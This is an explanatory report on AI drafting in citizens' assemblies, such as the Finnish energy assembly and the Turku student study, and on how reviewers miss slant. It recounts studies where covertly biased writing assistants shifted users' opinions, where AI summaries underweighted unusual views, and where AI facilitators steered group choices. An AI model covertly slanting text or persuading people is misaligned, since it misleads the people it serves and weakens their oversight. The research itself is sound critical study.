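Opinions of AI later recovered. Members rated its use in the discussions on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 10 (useful), averaging 6.86 after the first session, 5.82 after the third and 6.71 at the end. The facilitators' ratings changed much more, falling from 8.2 to 3.6 before rising to 6.1. Between the low and final ratings, the assembly had moved on to texts that members could rewrite. This fits the idea that the right to edit makes AI drafts more acceptable, though ChatGPT's task was also easier by then, particularly for the recommendations.

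### Drafts that members could rewrite

The factual part of the group statement began with 27 claims from the small groups. Between sessions, the organisers used ChatGPT to group similar claims under headings and condense them to at most ten. They emailed the result to members before the second Zoom meeting, where the small groups judged whether each claim was relevant, reliable and understandable, and reworked the wording in response to comments from other groups. Members then voted, and the eight claims with the most votes went into the statement.

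This was a much stronger form of review than ranking two fixed questions, but Jäske and colleagues admit that editing the condensed facts needed more time than the organisers had allowed. Facilitators had to type the edits into a shared spreadsheet, share their screens so that members could approve the wording, and keep the discussion going, all at the same time. At the end of the day, members rated how finished the claims were at 4.72 out of 10, and facilitators rated them at 3.6. Jäske and colleagues also found this kind of work easier in person than online.

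Editing also introduced problems. One facilitator reported that group members were unhappy with other groups' final versions, finding them imprecise and illogical in places. The facilitator suggested adding a round in which a different group would check that each claim was accurate and made sense. The final versions combined text from ChatGPT and two or more groups, and the latest changes had received the least scrutiny.

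A fact-check of the eight chosen claims then found one that needed correcting, which is not a trivial share for a text meant to explain the energy system to every Finn. The check came after the members' edits, so it provides little evidence of how accurate ChatGPT's version had been. It also covered only the chosen claims, so it couldn't show whether something important among the original 27 had been lost.

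The organisers gave ChatGPT a smaller task for the recommendations. It sorted the groups' more than 120 preliminary recommendations by topic, one theme at a time, and the organisers did not instruct it to shorten them. Members merged and rewrote the recommendations themselves over the final weekend, in small groups and in sessions with everyone present. They voted on each recommendation by paper ballot, adopted 22 and approved the whole statement unanimously by show of hands.

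The facilitators thought the sorting had gone well and made it easier to remove duplicates. Some still wanted a person to check it, because interesting details and viewpoints from the discussions might get lost. Sorting is probably the safer job to give a model, since every original recommendation should still be there for members to read. But it isn't neutral, because people are more likely to merge two proposals that appear under the same heading.

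Headings set for an AI draft can carry over into the final statement. For the climate plan, the organisers told ChatGPT to use four headings, three naming specific measures and the fourth for everything else. The adopted statement has the same four headings, almost word for word. For the other themes, they let ChatGPT choose the headings, and the final text has plain numbered lists. The organisers may have had good reason to follow the plan's structure, as the ministries needed advice on those measures. But the people editing the text kept that structure through two days of work, although they were free to change it.

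Members were less pleased with the final recommendations than their unanimous vote suggests. On average, they rated the recommendations 6.35 for usefulness (standard deviation 3.10) and 6.33 for truthfulness, while the facilitators rated them 7.3 and 8.9. Jäske and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups' averages directly, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about letting a facilitator approve a text on the members' behalf.

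The assembly may also have understated ChatGPT's role to outsiders. The introduction to the statement presents the text as entirely the members' work and mentions AI only for condensing questions and for grouping the preliminary facts and recommendations. According to the researchers, ChatGPT also condensed the facts. The opening summary of their report, which ChatGPT wrote and the researchers checked and edited, describes a still larger role for AI in drafting the statement and shaping its structure. Members rewrote the facts afterwards, so the claim of authorship is defensible. Still, an official who read only the statement would not learn that a model had reduced 27 claims to ten or fewer before members chose among them.

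### The facilitators' remedy

In the final survey, several facilitators asked that members have the right to edit AI summaries and groupings. One proposed running the same prompt on the same material a few times and having a person choose the best and most diverse result, or at least giving the process more human guidance.

This would take little effort, and it might have helped in the third session, where one attempt might have kept a specific question that the others left out. The organisers had already done much the same with the background summary, and it seems to have worked well.

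Choosing among several drafts would probably have helped less in the first session, because every run would have had the same instruction to look for recurring themes. The person choosing would also need to know what to look for. The facilitators had rated the first set of questions 7.9 for diversity, and most of them might well have picked it as the best of several. Varying the instructions between runs, for example by asking for the most critical questions in one of them, would make the alternatives more useful, as would reading each draft beside the members' own list.

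More broadly, Jäske and colleagues recommend that organisers return every AI output to the people who supplied the material, with enough time to edit it. They want members to criticise the output together instead of only filling in surveys about it, and to have the final say on the statement. They argue that such review would let a group restore the radical ideas, marginal views and critical questions that a model may have lost.

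It's a sensible plan, and the assembly's later sessions partly followed it. But nobody recorded whether members put back anything that ChatGPT had removed, so the plan's main promised benefit is unconfirmed. One facilitator also wondered whether people would take less care over their writing if they saw it as raw material for AI, although no member had said so directly.

### The 2026 experiment

The Turku team has since run a larger study that addresses some of these weaknesses. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, describe a randomised experiment from spring 2026 in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. In its two-by-two design, groups used AI to learn about the topic, to bring different viewpoints together, for both or for neither.

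The student event was called Student Compass. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* that 470 students took part, in 86 groups that met on Zoom for about two hours. Each group wrote questions for an expert and then agreed on three recommendations to the university, making 258 in all. The university's AI specialists and an AI agent built for the event answered the questions, and a language model helped develop the recommendations. Only some groups had this support, according to the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*.

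The effects of AI don't appear to have been published yet. Kulha and colleagues say those results will come later. They report that students rated the facilitators' impartiality at 9.4 out of 10 and the fairness of the drafting process at 8.4, but these are averages across all the groups, with and without AI.

The results, which are still pending, should answer some questions the energy assembly left open. Because the groups with and without AI discussed the same topic in the same format, a difference between them would be much easier to attribute to AI. The design also separates the effects of AI help with learning from those of AI help with writing. The researchers plan to compare students' knowledge, attitudes and trust, and their views on the quality of the discussion and its outcome. If the four conditions are of similar size, each has about 20 groups. That is enough to detect large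 effects but perhaps not subtle ones, since members of a group influence one another's answers.

The experiment can't show whether human review works, because it doesn't vary review. Every group had a trained facilitator, and the published design doesn't compare groups where someone checks the AI's text with groups where nobody does. If the groups with AI produce recommendations as good as the other groups', the comparison won't show whether the model wrote good drafts or the students repaired bad ones.

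Surveys alone would also fail to show whether criticism had been left out, as in 2025, when people gave high marks to a set of questions without it. Researchers could check for this using the students' preliminary recommendations, since each student was supposed to write down at least one, with a reason, before the joint drafting began. They could count how many of those ideas reached the final three in groups with and without AI, and whether unusual or critical ones did worse. If they also kept the model's intermediate drafts, they could see which ideas it dropped and which of those the students restored. The students had little time to restore ideas because they had to draft and finish three recommendations in 30 minutes.

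The study also shows that people, too, can lose detail when they summarise texts. According to the University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* (2026), the researcher Katariina Kulha summarised the recommendations, and the report reduces all 258 to six messages. One of these is that AI must be used responsibly, which is at least as vague as anything the Finnish members complained about in 2025. The vice rector who received the recommendations was delighted that they were very much in line with what the university was already doing. However, the organisers also gave the university all 258 in their original wording, so anyone there can check whether the summary left out the awkward ones.

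## What slant looks like in AI drafts and whether people notice it

The organisers in Finland noticed the missing critical questions partly because they had the members' full list. A reviewer with only the draft would find slant harder to see, and how much harder depends on the kind of slant.

### Three kinds of slant

Suppose 20 residents discuss whether to close Market Street, their town's main shopping street, to cars. Nine want it closed all week, seven want it left open, and four want it closed only at weekends. Two of the seven say they can't walk far and need someone to drive them to the pharmacy. A language model then drafts a summary and a ballot.

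The summary might correctly identify the largest group but say that it wants to "give the street back to people". This wording is loaded because it presents a traffic measure as the return of something taken and implies that people in cars aren't people.

Or the summary might describe the nine residents' position in plain words and add that others worry about trade. If it never mentions the pharmacy, it omits a view, even though every sentence in it may be true.

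The ballot might offer only two options, closing the street all week or leaving it open, and omit weekend closure, which could well have won. If everyone who preferred one of the other options ranked weekend closure second, it would beat full closure by 11 votes to 9 and no closure by 13 to 7. On the two-option ballot, its four supporters have to vote for something else, and nobody learns how many others would have accepted it.

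A factual error is easier to deal with than slanted wording. If the summary wrongly said that 12 residents wanted full closure, a facilitator could recount and everyone would accept the result. Nobody can settle a dispute about wording this way, because there is no agreed neutral text to compare the draft with. Even "close the street" isn't quite neutral, since a cyclist might say that the plan opens it. A reviewer who strikes out the loaded phrase has to replace it, and the other side may object to the replacement too.

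An omission leaves nothing in the draft to check, so *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) starts from the source. It swaps one fact in the source for others of the same type and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. In the example, this could mean replacing "pharmacy" with "library" in the discussion notes. The probability should drop if the summary mentions the pharmacy and stay about the same if it doesn't. But someone has to choose which fact to test, so the method works best when the checker already suspects what is missing.

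*OmitEHR* (2026) looks for omissions in AI summaries of hospital records in two steps. The first is to identify which sentences in the record belong in the summary, and the second is to check whether the summary covers them. The developers trained a model for the first step on past summaries written by clinicians. The program then checks only the sentences it ranks as most important. Lengthening that list catches more omissions but gives reviewers more to read.

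Citizens' assemblies would struggle to copy the first step. Doctors may broadly agree on what belongs in a discharge summary, but the group discussing Market Street is partly arguing about whether a short statement should include two residents' trips to the pharmacy.

A missing option can be even harder to find, because the source may not contain it either. If the four supporters of weekend closure had kept quiet, comparing the ballot with the notes would not reveal the omission, and someone would have to think of the idea independently.

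A model may not fill such gaps. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. About 60% of the claims in the AI comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in the human comments, and only 0.8% of the AI claims drew on experience. Among the human commenters, industry wrote mostly about cost, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety, so the full range of concerns came from the mix of people. A model asked what else the Market Street ballot needs might well suggest a consultation period before mentioning anyone's trip to the pharmacy.

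### What older models did

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured how often summaries steer the reader's interpretation, for example through evaluative wording or selective emphasis. In one of their examples, a human-written summary says shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A machine's summary of the same article says the country has been "hit by a growing scandal". Both may be accurate, but the machine's wording also steers how readers feel about the facts.

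The test used 15,499 short summaries of BBC News articles from 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed in this sense, and an expert labelled 320 of them as a check. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had called framed and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. If the models called half of a system's summaries framed, the estimated rate would be

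0.5 × 77.8% + 0.5 × 16.3% ≈ 47%

Larger systems such as GPT-4 often had higher rates of framing than human writers. By the same measure, about 53% of human-written summaries of political news were framed, as were 31% of those about health and science. The human rates are perhaps more useful to a reviewer, because a facilitator who rewrites a machine's sentence may replace its frame with another.

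A summary may also repeat a frame that was already in the article, so framing in this sense isn't the same as slant. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring slant in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by comparing the tone of each summary with that of its source. They tested GPT-3.5, Phi-3 and two versions of Llama 3 on news interviews and product reviews. The models changed the tone in 21.86% of cases.

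In the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, which happened in about 9% to 13% of summaries, depending on the model. Changes from neutral to negative were nearly as common, at 7% to 9%. Reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1%. Readers might well notice if a summary turned a complaint into praise, but if it turned the complaint into a calm description, they could mistake that for careful summarising.

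### Newer measurements

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The test closest to a real deliberation is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which covers 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, such as tipping and refugee policy, and had the models summarise them. They asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and then rate a summary, partly on how well it reflected their view. They then trained a small model on these ratings to estimate how well each summary represented each opinion.

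Unusual opinions scored lower with every model. The gap averaged about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 when the opinions were split at random. One point on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on this scale, so the gap is about 0.3 of a rating point. This is small but very consistent, and an average can hide cases where a view disappeared altogether. The study doesn't include human-written summaries, so it can't show whether a facilitator would have treated unusual opinions better.

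The researchers also asked 1,000 people about tariffs and whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower than the others. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people whose opinions a program had flagged as unusual. One person who felt in the minority wrote only that more data was needed, which many others had also said. Another person argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race but didn't feel unusual. A reviewer who asks which participants feel unheard will therefore find different gaps from one who looks for rare ideas.

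Recent evidence has weakened an older concern that models favour whatever comes first in their input, which would give an advantage to the first people to speak. Alessa and colleagues found that about 6% of summaries leaned too heavily on the beginning of the source. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but its test, with two models and up to 1,000 opinions, found no consistent pattern.

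In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) didn't find a significant order effect either. They had 13 openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarise news events that left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets had all covered. The summaries gave centrist coverage too little weight and partisan coverage too much. Medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones, so bigger models may not fix this slant.

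Huang and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair, giving them each outlet's political leaning, and having the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several drafts. Some of these remedies helped some models, but none fixed the tone of the summaries towards the people and organisations that the articles mentioned most. A reviewer who only checks that a summary names both sides' leaders could therefore miss that it describes one of them more kindly.

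Statements written by people may be no fairer than AI drafts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used a model to simulate lawmakers from six Swiss parties discussing 12 projects that went to a popular vote. The AI-written statements, of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), generally covered more of a party's internal range of views than its own press release did. However, press releases promote a party line, which makes them a weak comparison, and real lawmakers might have disagreed in other ways. The advantage also varied across the political spectrum, and a tool that improves coverage on average can still introduce slant if it represents some parties better than others.

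These studies mostly used older models, and current ones may well choose calmer words and cover more views. But like a human writer, they still have to leave something out when a group asks for half a page.

### Whether readers notice

To test whether people notice slant, researchers have mostly given them a biased writing assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had help from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended view.

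Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether the suggestions had been reasonable and balanced. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% noticed, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced.

These figures aren't direct estimates of how often reviewers would notice slant. The participants were trying to write a post, not to find slant, and they saw the suggestions a sentence or so at a time. The survey question combined "reasonable" with "balanced", and no group used a fair assistant for comparison. Some of the 30% might also have objected to a fair assistant if it included arguments they disliked.

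The researchers also asked about people's earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant had already changed some people's minds. In the survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone. Someone whose opinion had changed might therefore be counted as having agreed with the assistant from the start.

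Still, the difference between 10% and 30% is large, as one would expect if people find slant hard to see when it matches their own opinion. A facilitator who privately wants Market Street closed may read "give the street back to people" as a good summary of what residents said.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, tested the same idea again with 2,582 people and more topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. In the second, they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4.

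Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people's opinions moved almost half a point towards the AI assistant's on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, this was true even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Yet about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

In the first experiment, some people read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. The list had less influence than the live suggestions. That could matter for reviewers who edit the AI's text instead of only judging it, although correcting a finished draft is different from accepting phrases while composing. Rejecting a suggestion evidently didn't cancel its effect, so a facilitator who deletes a loaded phrase may still have a slightly altered idea of what the group said.

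### Warnings

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Opinions shifted just as much in both groups, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which an AI gave recommendations in a medical setting. People followed fewer wrong recommendations when the researchers emphasised the AI's risk of error than when the researchers gave the same information as an accuracy rate. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they saw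 it as politically biased.

People may need a definite claim to resist before a warning helps. A medical recommendation can be wrong, and someone arguing with ChatGPT can see which view it is defending. An assistant that finishes people's sentences makes no open claim, so a warning about it leaves them unsure what to do differently. If that's right, telling facilitators what kind of slant to look for will help more than telling them that AI drafts may contain slant. However, nobody in these experiments was reviewing a text on behalf of a group. Opinion change is also not the same as detection, since a warned reviewer might spot more slant and still be influenced by it.

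### Groups that liked their AI facilitator

Groups may fail to notice an AI steering their discussion, just as individuals may miss slant in suggestions for their own writing. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found little sign that groups noticed such steering. Groups of three discussed by text chat how to divide money between charities, and their choices helped determine where a real $7,200 went. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, every group had one five-minute discussion without AI and two with different AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarised, while the other followed a list of principles for dealing with problems such as agreeing too early.

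Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, although groups already agreed closely without help, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred the discussions with AI, and many praised it for making sure everyone was heard. The transcripts don't support that praise, because participation was about as unequal with AI as without it. The variance in how many messages each member sent, a measure of unequal participation, was 2.22 without AI, 2.39 with the summarising facilitator and 2.14 with the other. Members also sent slightly fewer messages when an AI was present, about 14 per discussion instead of 15.

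The AI did change where the money went. The share given to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory, so another team should repeat it. But these shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, since each had a p-value below 0.001 and there are only 18 such comparisons across two facilitators and nine charities.

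Their transcripts suggest how this happened. The facilitators often restated a split that someone had proposed, including some outliers, and the restated numbers then became a starting point for everyone else. A reviewer who checked each message against the chat might have passed every one, because someone had proposed each split. The slant lay in which proposals the AI repeated. Unusual opinions tend to get less weight in written summaries, but here some of them gained weight, so reviewers can't correct for slant by always favoring unusual views.

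AI facilitation can be useful and can make participation more equal. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) gave 281 groups a problem in which each member had different facts about three imaginary cities. One city was best when the group combined all the facts, but each member's own set pointed to another. Each group had help from GPT-4o, help from a lay human facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share, or no help. GPT-4o drew out more information by raising the engagement of the least active members, with little negative effect on how people felt about the task. Neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators had a significant effect on which city groups chose.

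Decisions did improve with a newer model. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups a similar puzzle about hiring. GPT-5 summarised, encouraged quiet members and argued against choices that a group seemed to be settling on too fast. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%), compared with 26 of the 46 groups that got AI help in private messages (56.5%) and the same number of the 46 that got it in the group chat. Members' shares of the words were about as unequal with AI as without it.

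The better result may be partly due to the model, the smaller groups or the facilitator's habit of arguing back. The result is strong evidence that an AI facilitator can help a group use what its members know. But the puzzle had a right answer, unlike the question of whether to close Market Street. Members with AI help also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, after an adjustment for how much each group talked. More agreement is welcome when it leads to the correct candidate, but in a dispute about values it might only mean that some people gave in sooner.

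Participants' satisfaction can also improve without any change in the result. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI facilitators that followed prompts written by the researchers with one that followed rules a model had learned from earlier discussions. People felt safer, more heard and less irritated with the facilitator that used the learned rules, while their groups did about as well at the tasks. The comparison was between two separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed.

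Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a draft is fair. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's high ratings show that a model can find frames that appeal to people with different starting positions, not that deliberation has succeeded. Organisers can learn from ratings whether people can accept a text, which matters if the group has to endorse it, but they learn much less about who or what the text left out.

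### What a reviewer could see unaided

The table gives a rough judgement, based on this indirect evidence, for a facilitator who has read the Market Street drafts but doesn't have the notes.

| Slant | Could the facilitator see it? | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| "Give the street back to people" | Probably, unless they agree with it | A reader who opposes closure |
| Slightly warmer words for one side throughout | Sometimes | The residents' own wording |
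| No mention of the pharmacy | Only if they heard the point and remember it | The full notes |
| No weekend option, though four people wanted it | Quite possibly, since the gap between the two options is visible | The full notes |
| A missing option that nobody raised | Only if they think of it themselves | Someone who knows the subject or has tried other solutions |

Loaded phrases are the easiest slant to catch because they are visible in the text, and a reviewer can ask whether the other side would use the same words. Reviewers may still miss them, since most people in the 2023 writing experiment who disagreed with the assistant didn't call it one-sided. A reviewer who has the whole text and is looking for slant should do better, but how much better is unknown. A slight slant is harder to catch because no single word is biased enough to remove.

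Whether people notice a missing option depends a lot on which other options are on the ballot. If the only choices are closing a street all week and never closing it, people are likely to ask about something in between. But when the ballot lists six sensible measures, they might not notice that a seventh somebody had proposed was left out.

An omitted view is probably the hardest of the three to find from the draft alone, unless the reviewer sat with the two residents and remembers what they said about the pharmacy.

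## Why reviewers approve drafts they should have stopped

Even with the full notes, the facilitator in the Market Street example would have to search deliberately to find the pharmacy missing from the draft, and a draft that reads well gives a reviewer little reason to search. Psychologists have studied this problem as automation bias since the 1990s, starting with flying. Later work covers doctors, recruiters and bank staff.

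### An experiment with a flight simulator

In the late 1990s, a research group working with NASA asked 80 students to fly a simple simulated aircraft. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, the students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

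There were 100 events over eight flights. The researchers programmed the aid to miss six events and give a wrong instruction on six others. They had told the students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The researchers call these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. A facilitator who approves a summary containing an invented claim makes a commission error. Failing to notice that a summary leaves out a view is closer to an omission error.

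Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. AI drafts could likewise improve the average summary while making reviewers less likely to catch the remaining faults.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still didn't check it enough, so a facilitator who says they are sceptical of AI isn't necessarily a careful reviewer.

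### How checking lapses

Divided attention is probably the best-established cause. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the early experiments and concludes that people become complacent when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine. This affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The Finnish facilitators who typed edits and shared their screens while running a discussion were dividing their attention in this way.

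People also review less carefully after a run of good outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

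| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, so the figures don't show how much worse people did with wrong suggestions than they would have done unaided. The researchers also invented the suggestions, and people might soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. Even so, experience clearly helped, though not enough. Nine fair summaries can build the same kind of trust in an assembly without anyone intending it, and members may then approve a tenth that is unfair.

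People also check less when they feel that checking is someone else's job. In the simulator, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. This is only a correlation, and students who had done badly may have been looking for an excuse.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. They may have relied on each other as well as on the aid, though the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which probably distracted them. Training students about the two kinds of error led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

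Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee more checking, even when no machine is involved. In Ireland in 2017, lawyers, officials and a steering group all approved a draft ballot that left out the rights of the pregnant woman.

Time pressure makes the other problems worse. Human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). An assembly's schedule may leave a facilitator ten minutes between sessions, enough to read 2,500 words at about 250 words a minute. That might cover the notes from one or two tables.

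Proper checking can also use up the time that the draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Reviewers therefore have a reason to skim when an organiser has adopted AI to save time.

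### Doctors who passed on planted errors

A facilitator checking an AI draft is probably most like a doctor checking an AI-drafted reply to a patient. Both read fluent text that someone else will rely on, and both can edit it. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 drafted replies to fictitious patients, four of which contained a serious error.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to the parent of a child who had the symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

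In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians may have softened the tone or added a greeting. An organiser could easily mistake a facilitator's tracked changes for proof of a thorough check, when the facilitator may have improved every sentence without asking what was missing.

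Review still did some good. If the physicians introduced no errors of their own, about 15% of the messages they sent were flawed, compared with 22% of the drafts (four of 18). Patients would expect a far larger improvement from a doctor's approval.

The study was small and the patients weren't real. It also had no group checking replies written by a colleague, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to the text coming from AI. Reviewers miss planted errors in human work too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted. Some of what looks like automation bias may be the difficulty of checking plausible text.

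### Advice that reviewers knew was biased

The fault studied in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre was closer to slant than a misspelled drug name is, because it was a bias towards certain people and the overseers had been told about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

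The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told both advised groups how their AI treated gender and nationality.

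The professionals were as likely to follow one as the other, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

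The biased advice still influenced decisions. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. Reviewers can apparently override much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

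The professionals also overrode the fair AI partly to favour applicants they liked, and they followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. Their preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so the AI didn't necessarily make them more biased. But their overrides show that not every rejection by a reviewer is a correction. If a facilitator replaces a fair sentence with one that suits their own opinion, the record will show a human overruling the AI, as the safeguard was meant to allow.

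HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports similar evidence from a University of Washington experiment. People picked three of five candidates for an interview, sometimes with racially biased advice from an AI. Four of the five had equal credentials, yet people's choices mirrored the bias in the advice. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control how biased it was.

These hiring experiments are useful here because a hiring decision, like a choice of wording, often has no single right answer to check against, though choosing between applicants is different from approving a summary.

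### Workshops where ChatGPT's text went unquestioned

The evidence from the setting most like an assembly comes from *Questionable devices* (Waller, Moats and colleagues, 2024), which reports on workshops in London, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast on removing carbon dioxide from the air. There were eight groups of about eight people. Each group agreed on a question for ChatGPT in the morning, spent several hours discussing three removal methods with material chosen by experts, and then read a printout of ChatGPT's answer.

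The researchers had hoped that an odd and unreliable text would provoke criticism of the whole exercise, including their own part in it, but it mostly didn't. Almost every answer was a list, and almost every group described it with words like "summary", "overview" or "comprehensive". People in most groups saw it as a starting point for finding out more. They were judging the layout as much as the content, since a numbered list looks as if someone has surveyed the subject.

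Some people did catch problems. One Edinburgh group had asked how low-income families in the UK could help to remove carbon, but every suggestion in the answer was about reducing emissions. A participant named Meera pointed out the difference. The group had spent the day on that distinction, so its members had something definite to compare the answer with. The moderators had also asked everyone what was familiar in the text and what was new, and a reviewer with a deadline is unlikely to get that much prompting.

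Others noticed the tone and liked it. A participant named Rory observed that ChatGPT's answer used words like "promising", while the experts' material had said "poorly understood". Having two texts to compare helped him identify the frame almost exactly, but he didn't object to it. Another participant, Anja, called the methods they had discussed "wishy-washy" and said that reading the answer had made her a lot more positive about carbon removal.

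The moderators had decided not to judge the text. When a participant named Seamus asked whether a commercial product would be biased in its owner's favour, a moderator replied that its designers would say they were trying to make it as unbiased as they could. "They would say that," Seamus answered. Professional neutrality may make facilitators worse reviewers if they feel that calling a draft slanted means taking a side.

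These groups used ChatGPT 3.5, and a current model would be less likely to confuse removal with reduction. ChatGPT was also given only the question, so it was not summarizing the discussion when it left out the day's three methods. The workshops also had no human-written text for comparison. They show that people can take machine-written text at face value even after hours of discussing the subject, but not how often this happens.

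### Reviewers who reject too much

Outside experiments, many people don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported a 19.4% rate of AI draft use among 75 health professionals in New York over most of a year. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low uptake in other live trials, where clinicians almost always had to edit a draft before sending it.

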